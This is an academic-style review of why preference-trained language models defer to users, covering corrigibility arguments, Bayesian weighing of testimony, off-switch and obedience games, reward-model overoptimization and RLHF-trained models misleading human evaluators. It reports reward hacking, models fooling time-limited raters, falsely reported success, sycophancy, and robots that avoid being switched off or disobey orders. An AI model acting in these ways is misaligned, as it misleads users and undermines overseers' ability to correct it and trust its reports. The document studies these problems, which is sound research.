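Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) uses an engineering analogy to object to the basin argument. Shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake will soon fix every leak they see there. To know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory for a system that has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and reasoned at length about its own motives. They can train away each bad behaviour they notice without learning whether they have removed its cause. The system can't help much, because it can't reliably predict how it will change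 either.

Gillen imagines many flaws that would pass every available test, and concludes from this that the route is almost certain to fail. Imagined flaws are weak support for such a confident forecast, and Gillen admits that the exercise may overstate the risk. But the objection shows a gap in the ravine picture, because an agent that wants to help with its own correction can report only the faults that it or its developers can find.

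### From endorsement to compliance

Arthur is designed to seek approval, whereas RLHF only makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trained policy doesn't have to predict anyone's approval. Christiano warned in *Approval directed agents* that agents selected for winning approval in tests might not seek it in general, just as evolution did not make humans reliably maximise their offspring. At the time he doubted that this kind of selection could produce an approval-directed agent, but he later thought it probably could.

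Getting from reward to a lasting disposition takes a further argument, which the hopeful and critical versions share:

1. Reward follows human endorsement.
2. Across many prompts, the feature of an answer that best predicts endorsement is compliance with what the person wants or believes.
3. A general disposition to comply is simpler than a separate rule for each kind of prompt.
4. Training therefore produces the general disposition, which spreads to new people and tasks.

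Simplicity could lead a reward model to favor compliance even on topics that no rater ever saw. Suppose raters compare answers on 1,000 topics and choose the more compliant answer 88% of the time on each, which corresponds to a gap of 2 points in reward. The model could learn a separate bonus for compliance on each topic, or one bonus that applies everywhere. In the simplest case, the model adds up weighted features and starts with every weight at zero. Every comparison changes the shared weight, but only one in a thousand changes the weight for any given topic. The shared weight ends up supplying 1.998 of the 2 points, so a compliant answer on a new topic gets almost the whole bonus.

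Large networks are far messier than this toy case, and even here the same thing would happen with any feature that raters favour everywhere, including accuracy. The calculation supports the claim that training favours general dispositions over piecemeal rules, but it gives no reason to think that the disposition a model learns will be compliance.

That depends on what best predicts endorsement, and "wants or believes" combines two different things. A rater will nearly always prefer an answer that shortens an email when the user asked for a shorter email, but that doesn't mean the rater will prefer an answer that accepts the user's wrong date for a treaty. A model could learn to carry out requests without giving any weight to the user's opinions about facts. Researchers have since measured whether raters reward agreement with mistaken beliefs.

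The two versions also differ on what counts as pleasing someone. Hopeful researchers can say that people generally want to know when they are wrong, so an agent that cared about their approval would correct the date. Critics can answer that the reward reflects only what raters liked at the time. Hugh's hypothetical rating comes after hours of thought, while the raters in the robotics and Atari study took only seconds.

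In the interview *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, calls the two outcomes "saints" and "sycophants." Saints care about doing what people really want, while sycophants only want people to say they did a good job, even if they have to do things they know those people wouldn't want. She worries that both would produce the same output during training, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by their record.

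### How far InstructGPT's compliance spread

The early evidence for a general disposition to defer to people comes from InstructGPT. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked its answers about as much as those who had. But the comparison didn't test whether the model gave way to new users' opinions.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on tasks that were rare in its training data, more than 96% of which was in English. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story. They also asked about the purpose of a list in a short computer program. GPT-3 answered in about half of their attempts, but in one it produced four multiple-choice options instead. InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite right. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign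 that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions.

The evidence is suggestive but slight. The researchers picked prompts that illustrated the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred, though they did not pick among the outputs. InstructGPT also often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Because it was trained to imitate human-written answers before its preference training, we can't tell from the examples which kind of training was responsible.

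Tests of toxic language give better evidence that the model had learned to comply. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the difference disappeared, and when explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its tendency to follow instructions even when this could cause harm was perhaps its greatest limitation. The result is hard to explain as a learned preference for pleasant text. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so the developers had asked for at least some of this obedience.

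InstructGPT's answer about eating socks gives no reason to think that preference training created the model's tendency to accept false premises, which looks like the best evidence for the critical version. GPT-3, which had no preference training, accepted the same premise even more readily, writing that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment and adding no caveat. Preference training evidently failed to remove the tendency.

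Ouyang and colleagues expected that training on more prompts with false premises would make models much less likely to accept them. If they were right, a model trained this way should get better at spotting false premises in general. But if the cause is a general tendency to comply, the model may learn to question premises and still give in when a user insists on a wrong answer.

### Raters give the reward, but users get the deference

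The argument is weakest where it assumes that a model trained to please raters will also try to please users. A contractor who ranks answers to a stranger's question has no personal reason to favour an answer that flatters the stranger. If the model learns to please whoever supplies the reward, it should learn to please contractors, who are not present when people use it. Ouyang and colleagues recognised part of the problem, noting that what a contractor inferred from a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

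One reply is that raters judge on the user's behalf. OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. If raters judge this way, the model should follow wishes a stranger could read in the prompt but miss purposes that only the context would reveal, since contractors could not see where an answer would appear. Its deference should also be uneven. A conscientious rater would respect the user's taste in poetry but want a wrong treaty date corrected, so the model should accept false claims mainly where raters didn't check them.

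Another reply is that raters are sometimes the users, as with visitors to Arena and Anthropic's crowdworkers, who rated their own conversations. Someone who has just stated an opinion may well enjoy seeing the model agree. If so, deference should increase with the share of labels that come from people judging replies to their own messages, and should weaken if strangers label the same conversations. This explanation fits InstructGPT less well, because contractors wrote some of the prompts used to train its reward model but may not have ranked answers to their own prompts, and all the prompts in the final reinforcement learning stage came from customers.

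A third reply is that training may select one character from the many kinds of people a base model has learned about from text, an obliging assistant who defers to whoever is asking. This explanation needs no special link between raters and users. OpenAI encouraged something like this by having raters mark whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. If this is right, the model should defer to anyone in the user's position, including people unlike the raters, and should defer less when playing a stern examiner. It might also become deferential from imitating example answers, before any training on preference labels.

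These explanations can all be true of one model, but they call for different remedies. Having strangers rate the responses would help if the model defers because people reward agreement with themselves, but it would do little about an obliging character. The character explanation also weakens the view as a whole, because it gives preference training a smaller part in teaching deference to users.

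### Wanting approval and deserving it

Even if training did produce an agent that wanted people's approval, the hopeful version would face another objection. People approve of what they think is good, and they can be wrong. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes notes that an agent built to maximise a human's evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human if that raises the score. Byrnes doubts that Iterated Distillation and Amplification (the IDA of the title), Christiano's programme for building approval-directed agents, would work.

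Byrnes nevertheless defends the underlying idea, drawing on a suggestion by the researcher Abram Demski. The agent should judge each plan by what the overseer would think of it now. Hugh might praise a plan to brainwash him once it had succeeded, but he would reject it today, so the agent would too. In Byrnes's human example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, but while planning this he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, which counts against going ahead.

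This shows that a mind can want approval and still be reluctant to cheat for it, but it doesn't show how to train such a mind, and Byrnes says he has no plan for doing so. A developer would have to replace Hugh with a learned imitation, which might differ from the real Hugh. The imitation would also have Hugh's limits, and might be unable to judge a plan that relied on science Hugh had never heard of. Gillen adds that an agent could easily win arguments against a crudely imagined overseer. If it imagined the overseer in fine detail, it would know the overseer's blind spots and could pursue things the overseer would miss.

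Christiano had offered a similar reply in *Approval directed agents*. If Arthur also chose the steps of its own reasoning by asking what Hugh would approve of, it wouldn't look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of the search. But InstructGPT's reward model scored only finished answers, so its training didn't apply this check to the reasoning behind them.

Christiano later stated the objection more sharply. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he imagines training an AI only on questions that people can answer reliably. It might learn to report honestly what it knows, or to predict what a person would say. Both policies do well in training, but they give different answers to questions that people couldn't have answered themselves. Mistakes in the training answers favour the second policy, which can reproduce them. An AI that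 already has to predict people for other purposes could also reuse that ability, whereas honest reporting might require it to learn to put its own knowledge into human language.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two cases that produce identical observations. In one, a diamond is still on its pedestal, and in the other it is gone. A model that simulates a human's answer says the diamond is there in both cases. A model that answers from its own information says the diamond is gone in the second case, and a rater who saw only the observations would mark that correct answer wrong.

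Christiano's answer is to improve the overseer, and he does not claim that ordinary RLHF is enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he describes his work on the method as a basic first step, meant to make research on its harder problems possible. He accepts that RLHF can train models to avoid behavior that looks bad while leaving behavior that is bad but looks fine. His proposed improvements include having AI systems help people evaluate answers and training models to answer correctly where people cannot easily judge the results.

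## The view that models learn how reliable different sources are

When a user objects and a model changes its answer, the model may be treating the objection as evidence. People who dispute a treaty date sometimes have information the model lacks, and a model that never changed its answer would make no use of it. On this view, a model has a prior about how reliable different sources are, and one that changes its answer too easily overestimates how often people like the user are right.

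### How far a disagreement should move a model

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 80% sure of one. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions picks the other. The probability that the model is right and the user is wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability that the user is right and the model is wrong is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, and it should keep its answer. If an expert who is right 95% of the time had disagreed instead, the two probabilities would be 0.04 and 0.19. The model's confidence should then fall to about 17%, and it should switch to the expert's answer.

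This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in log-odds. The model starts with log-odds of 1.39 in favour of its answer. The user's disagreement subtracts 0.41 and the expert's subtracts 2.94, the log-odds that each is right. So the model should switch only when the other party's probability of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer, which here is 80%.

The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are independent of one another and of the model's. Four independent users who are each right 60% of the time would lower the model's confidence in its answer to 44%, enough to justify switching. One user who repeats the same objection four times should leave it at 73%, because repetition adds no evidence. A model that keeps its answer through two objections and then changes it after a third "no, you're wrong" has made a mistake, unless the user gave a new reason.

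Suppose instead that the first user's disagreement brings the model down to 40%, not 73%. The model has overreacted, and there are two possible explanations. It may have given the user extra weight for being the user, which is deference. Or it may have assumed that the user is right 86% of the time, in which case 40% would be the correct result. Almost any shift towards a speaker fits some assumed reliability, so researchers can't tell from a single shift which explanation is right. To separate them, they have to change who is speaking without changing how likely the speaker is to be right, or the reverse.

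### Comparing the user with a third party

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried the first of these approaches. They asked models for probabilities about how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people would find some behaviour socially acceptable. Each question came with a piece of evidence, such as the country where the behaviour took place. In one condition, nobody gave an opinion. In another, a third party with a common first name believed the outcome would occur because of the evidence. In the last, the user stated this belief and reason, using the words "I believe".

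Their descriptive metric is the change in the log-odds of the model's answer from one condition to another. They count only the change that occurs when the user, rather than a third party, gives the opinion as sycophancy, since the opinion and the reason stay the same.

| Model | Shift from no opinion to a third party's | Further shift when the user holds the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
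| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All the further shifts were statistically significant, but they varied greatly in size. A shift of 1.16 would take a model from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 would take it from 50% to 52%. The two Llama models hardly responded to a third party but shifted a lot for the user, as a deferential model would. GPT-4o mini shifted only slightly more for the user than for a third party, which looks more like weighing testimony. These were all small or low-cost models, so leading models may behave differently.

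The comparison is fair only if the user is no better informed than a stranger. That assumption seems reasonable for these questions, but it would not hold if someone asked about their own job or symptoms. BASIL also never varied how reliable the speaker was, so it can detect whether a model gives extra weight to users, but not whether it would give more weight to a historian than to a stranger. Other researchers have varied both the source of a claim and its audience.

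The normative metric measures whether an opinion makes a model's reasoning less coherent. Atwell and colleagues asked each model how likely the outcome was before seeing the evidence, how likely the evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely it would be if the outcome did not occur. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence. The typical gap between that probability and the model's stated answer is calculated as the root mean square error, and the metric is how much this gap changes when someone adds an opinion.

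The gap was already large before the user gave an opinion, ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral. Adding the user's opinion increased it by 0.06 for the smaller Llama and 0.04 for the larger one, but the effect on the other models was small or inconsistent. Sometimes an opinion reduced the error because the model had moved too little and the opinion pushed it further in the right direction. The large initial gaps are evidence against any strong form of the reliability view, because a model that combines its own stated probabilities this badly is unlikely to weigh other people's claims precisely.

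The target is also questionable because Atwell and colleagues calculate it from the evidence alone, giving the opinion no weight. In the earlier example, the target would stay at 80% after the user disagreed, and a model that correctly moved to 73% would count as less rational. The choice is easier to defend in BASIL's own questions, where the speaker's only stated reason is evidence the model already has.

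### Training models to weigh evidence consistently

One of the two kinds of remedy Atwell and colleagues tested was calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that outcomes it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They had correct answers only for the questions without evidence, so they calibrated those initial probabilities and then scaled the later ones to match. The Brier score of the initial probabilities, which is their average squared error, fell from 0.296 to 0.158. The uncorrected models had done worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Correcting only the initial probabilities made the models less consistent with Bayes' rule, while correcting both sets made them more consistent.

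Calibration barely changed the extra effect of the user, which went from 1.163 to 1.165 for the smaller Llama. The scaling adds the same amount to a question's log-odds regardless of who holds the opinion, so it cancels when one condition is subtracted from another. A model can therefore have well-calibrated beliefs about the world and still give its user too much weight.

The other remedy was further training, which they tried on the smaller Llama. For BayesSFT, they took the 600 answers that came closest to Bayes' rule when nobody had given an opinion, and trained the model to give those answers in all three conditions. For BayesDPO, they gave the model pairs of candidate probabilities and marked the one closer to Bayes' rule as preferred, so they needed no human preference labels. Both methods significantly reduced the Bayesian error. The user's extra effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with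 BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

The effect of a third party's opinion, however, rose from about zero to 0.66 after BayesSFT. The total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, although an appendix gives 0.03 for the same quantity. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, BayesSFT increased the total from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. BayesSFT made the model treat users and third parties more alike, but didn't reliably make it less suggestible. The training also didn't reward giving more weight to better sources, because the correct answer was the same whoever spoke.

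A model's mistakes in weighing testimony can also mislead its users. Suppose a user is 60% sure of something and the model agrees only because the user said it. If the user thinks the model is right 80% of the time and treats its agreement as independent evidence, the user's confidence will rise to 86%, although neither has learned anything. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*: a rational user who receives examples chosen to fit a guess grows surer of the guess without getting closer to the truth.

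In an experiment testing this idea, 557 people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers are even. Only 5.9% of those who worked with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers. The chatbot could hold people back by choosing unhelpful examples, without stating anything false.

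### When a machine should let a person decide

The same reasoning applies to actions. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version in which the machine has to learn the goal from what the person does.

In one example, a person makes two items of stationery, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, the person would do slightly better to make two paperclips. But a robot that took this as a sign of a strong preference would make 90 more paperclips, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, provided the robot infers that they value the two about equally. *Corrigible Assistance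 in One Round* (2026) notes that in such games, what the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the framework to analyze when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or block it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always chooses correctly, only the good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

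A real person sometimes makes the wrong choice. If this happens at a rate ε, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

which is more than 2 as long as ε is below 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of doing harm by acting immediately. The rule is the same as for the disputed answer: let the other party decide when they are less likely than you to be wrong. A robot that is 90% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 10% of the time. One that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person ever errs.

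Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For an imperfect person, when the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, they found that

advantage of waiting = variance × responsiveness − |average value| × chance of being overruled

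Here, the variance measures the robot's uncertainty about the action's value, and responsiveness measures how much the person's probability of approving the action rises as its value increases. The paper's example of a low advantage is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's choices are weak evidence of whether it is driving well, so it should not show the toddler an off switch.

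This makes obedience more conditional than in Christiano's account of corrigibility, where the agent stops because the person wants it to. The robot in the off-switch game stops because the person's decision is good evidence that it should, so it will carry on if it is confident enough that the person is mistaken. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people choose imperfectly, a robot will keep deferring only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

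Developers can't solve this just by making robots less sure of everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but more uncertainty than the evidence justified also made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on what the robot can find out. If it has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information will sometimes avoid being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational and both play as well as possible. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

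### What obedience costs

A robot that always obeys will carry out people's mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values. The paper proves that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the person never errs. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. If the person makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more from disobeying but takes longer to learn, because that person's orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

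These results assume that the robot correctly models what people can care about. Suppose a delivery robot takes account of distance and slope but not traffic, and its owner keeps telling it to avoid a short, flat road. The robot will treat the orders as mistakes. In the simulations, robots that lacked some of the factors people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered all the relevant factors plus some irrelevant ones obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

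Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it could have made sense of each one on its own. If it often couldn't, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

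These models assume only that the person knows what they want, so the argument applies to a user's requests. It does not justify giving their factual claims more weight than the user's track record supports.

### A loss that doesn't ask for calibrated trust

The standard RLHF objective doesn't require a model to reason this way. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the usual Bradley–Terry fit assumes every rater chooses by the same rule. Some researchers give each rater a number that multiplies the gap between two answers' scores. A rater with a large multiplier nearly always picks the better answer, and one with a multiplier of 0 is guessing. A single number per rater may still be too simple, because the same person may judge code well and medical advice badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, showed that a leading RLHF algorithm of the time did not account for differences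 in reliability between raters or across subjects for the same rater.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, note that common methods treat a 3–2 vote among raters exactly like a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates the right label for each comparison, then how often each rater chooses that label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. In a dataset with 227 raters, the average reliability was 0.646, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random between the first answer, the second and a tie. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a simple vote.

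Training on the reweighted data usually helped. One Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, though a Qwen model trained in the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. But the method scores raters largely by how well they agree with one another, so it would lower the score of an expert who was right when the others were wrong. It also requires a record of who gave each label, which many public datasets lack. For the second of their two datasets, Huang and colleagues had to use each label's position in the list instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic problem: some raters may have had no preference to recover when they answered.

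Huang and colleagues estimate the reliability of the people who label answers, but a reliability prior concerns the people who make claims in prompts. A developer could therefore weight every label correctly and still train a model that believes strangers and experts equally.

The objective could reward good judgment indirectly. Suppose raters always check the facts and give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the original example, the model would average 0.73 points by keeping its answer and 0.27 by switching to the user's, so training would favour keeping it, whereas in the expert's case it would favour switching. But if raters also gave a bonus of more than about 0.45 points for agreeing with the user, switching would score higher in both cases. Whether RLHF teaches calibrated trust therefore depends on what raters reward, and even careful raters would teach the model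 which answer to give without teaching it how confident to be.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF also discourages models from staying uncertain about a user's goals, because it rewards single replies that raters like and so gives little reason to ask a clarifying question. They instead trained an assistant on an assistance game based on Minecraft, in which it helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible plans the person has in mind. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, produced an assistant that gave no help. Their own method separates predicting the person's actions and goals from choosing the assistant's actions. With help from the resulting assistant, a simulated person finished 80% of the house using 158 building actions, compared with 71% and 200 actions alone.

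The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Training can therefore produce a system that treats a person's behaviour as evidence, but this result required a different objective and a detailed simulation of the person.

### What pretraining may already supply

Defenders of the reliability view can reply that a model could learn whom to trust during pretraining rather than from preference labels. Pretraining text contains many examples of doctors correcting patients, rumours turning out to be false and forum users settling arguments by citing a manual. Learning who tends to be right would help the model predict how such text continues.

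Preference training would then start from these habits. Since it ideally only reweights answers the model could already give, what the base model learned about sources remains unless the reward discourages it. Suppose a model has learned to weigh the 60% user and the 95% expert correctly, and preference training then adds 1 to the log-odds of any answer that agrees with the person speaking. After the user disagrees, the model's confidence in its own answer falls to just under 50%, when it should be 73%. After the expert disagrees, it falls to 7%, when it should be 17%. The model still trusts the expert much more than the user, but gives both too much weight.

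A model can therefore have a prior about how reliable sources are and still be deferential. Its answers should then depend on the speaker's reliability, but also shift further towards the speaker's view than that reliability justifies. A purely deferential model would shift as far for the user as for the expert, while a model that only weighed evidence would show no extra shift for either.

The reply is weakest in its account of what pretraining teaches. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people will write, and people often believe confident or famous sources over well-informed ones. A base model could therefore learn whom people tend to believe rather than who is right, and preference training would preserve that habit just as well. Researchers have tested whether base models rank sources at all.

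## The view that models learn to satisfy the grader

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object while people judged it from video. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. It could learn this by trial and error without knowing that anyone was watching, because lining up its hand with the camera was easier than grasping and earned the same reward. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

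Some researchers think that most of what looks like respect for human judgment in language models comes from learning to score well. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and an answer needs a person's approval to score well. On this view, a model apologises, agrees or accepts a correction because answers like that have scored well before.

In a reward scheme from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model answering factual questions gets 1 point if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". If the grader never errs, answering scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. But if the grader accepts every right answer and also 30% of wrong ones, a model that is 40% likely to be right has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% chance of acceptance, so it does better to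 guess. The break-even point falls from 50% to about 29%, and the model would learn the same habit of guessing from a person or a computer program with this error rate.

The modest form of this view is only that training selects behaviour that scores well, whether or not the model represents the scoring. A bolder form is that capable models also learn to predict what their grader will reward and act on the prediction, which researchers call reward-seeking. The robot hand is evidence only for the modest form.

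### When the score rises and the answers get worse

If training pushes a policy far enough from the answers that raters compared, its score should keep rising while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

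They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. Both raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, even as the proxy score went on climbing. If d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

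best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a determines how quickly the answers improve, and b determines how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

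Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The gold score for best-of-n then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. Sampling more answers increases d slowly, because the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 answers, d is 2.4, and with 60,000 it is only 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to 60,000.

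Gao and colleagues explain the curves by two kinds of error. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, then picking high-scoring answers partly means picking answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

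Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, with a 6-billion-parameter policy reaching its best gold score at almost the same drift as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Penalizing drift had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

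These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now four years old, but later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the true score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the drift. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. It is less clear how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

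The experiments treated the gold model as correct by definition, so they could measure the damage from copying a rater imperfectly but not what happens when the rater is mistaken. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example.

### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models exploit the mistakes of real people. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set.

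The models had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one using a reward model built from judgments people made of similar arguments without a time limit, and another using a reward model built from votes on Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code.

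Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer. They approved more of the answers from the model trained with RLHF than from the model before that training, although its answers were correct hardly more often.

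| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

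An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so the evaluators had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the condition, made more errors after RLHF, which means the result was not due to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models did get better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often than the models trained on imperfect rewards. The fault therefore lies in those rewards rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

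These results can be explained without assuming that the model meant to mislead anyone. Training made approved answers more likely, and some approved answers were wrong but well argued. A method that had detected a deliberately deceptive model almost perfectly did little better than chance here. This may be because there was no deliberate deception to find, or because the method does not transfer from one kind of model to another.

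The models got better at making answers look right to people in general. This also doesn't look like deference, because no evaluator had voiced an opinion for the model to agree with, unlike the users of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattery. But the models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems or for raters with more time.

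### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time does not help a rater who never sees the relevant facts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues prove that when raters judge from partial observations, RLHF can lead a policy to make its results look better than they are, or to waste effort showing that they are good. They call the second behaviour overjustifying.

Suppose an assistant backs up a user's files and the rater sees only its closing message. The backup works 80% of the time. If the rater gives 1 point for a message that reports success and 0 for one that reports failure, an assistant that reports honestly averages 0.8 and one that always reports success averages 1. Now suppose the backup has worked, but a more cautious rater gives only 0.8 points for a report of success alone. With a long log attached, the report gets 1 point, minus 0.1 for the time the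 user spends reading the log. Attaching the log raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers the real value of the backup from 1 to 0.9.

Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters can see and using that model to correct their judgments. The method improved performance in small proof-of-concept experiments, but to use it a developer would have to know what the raters saw and what they concluded from it.

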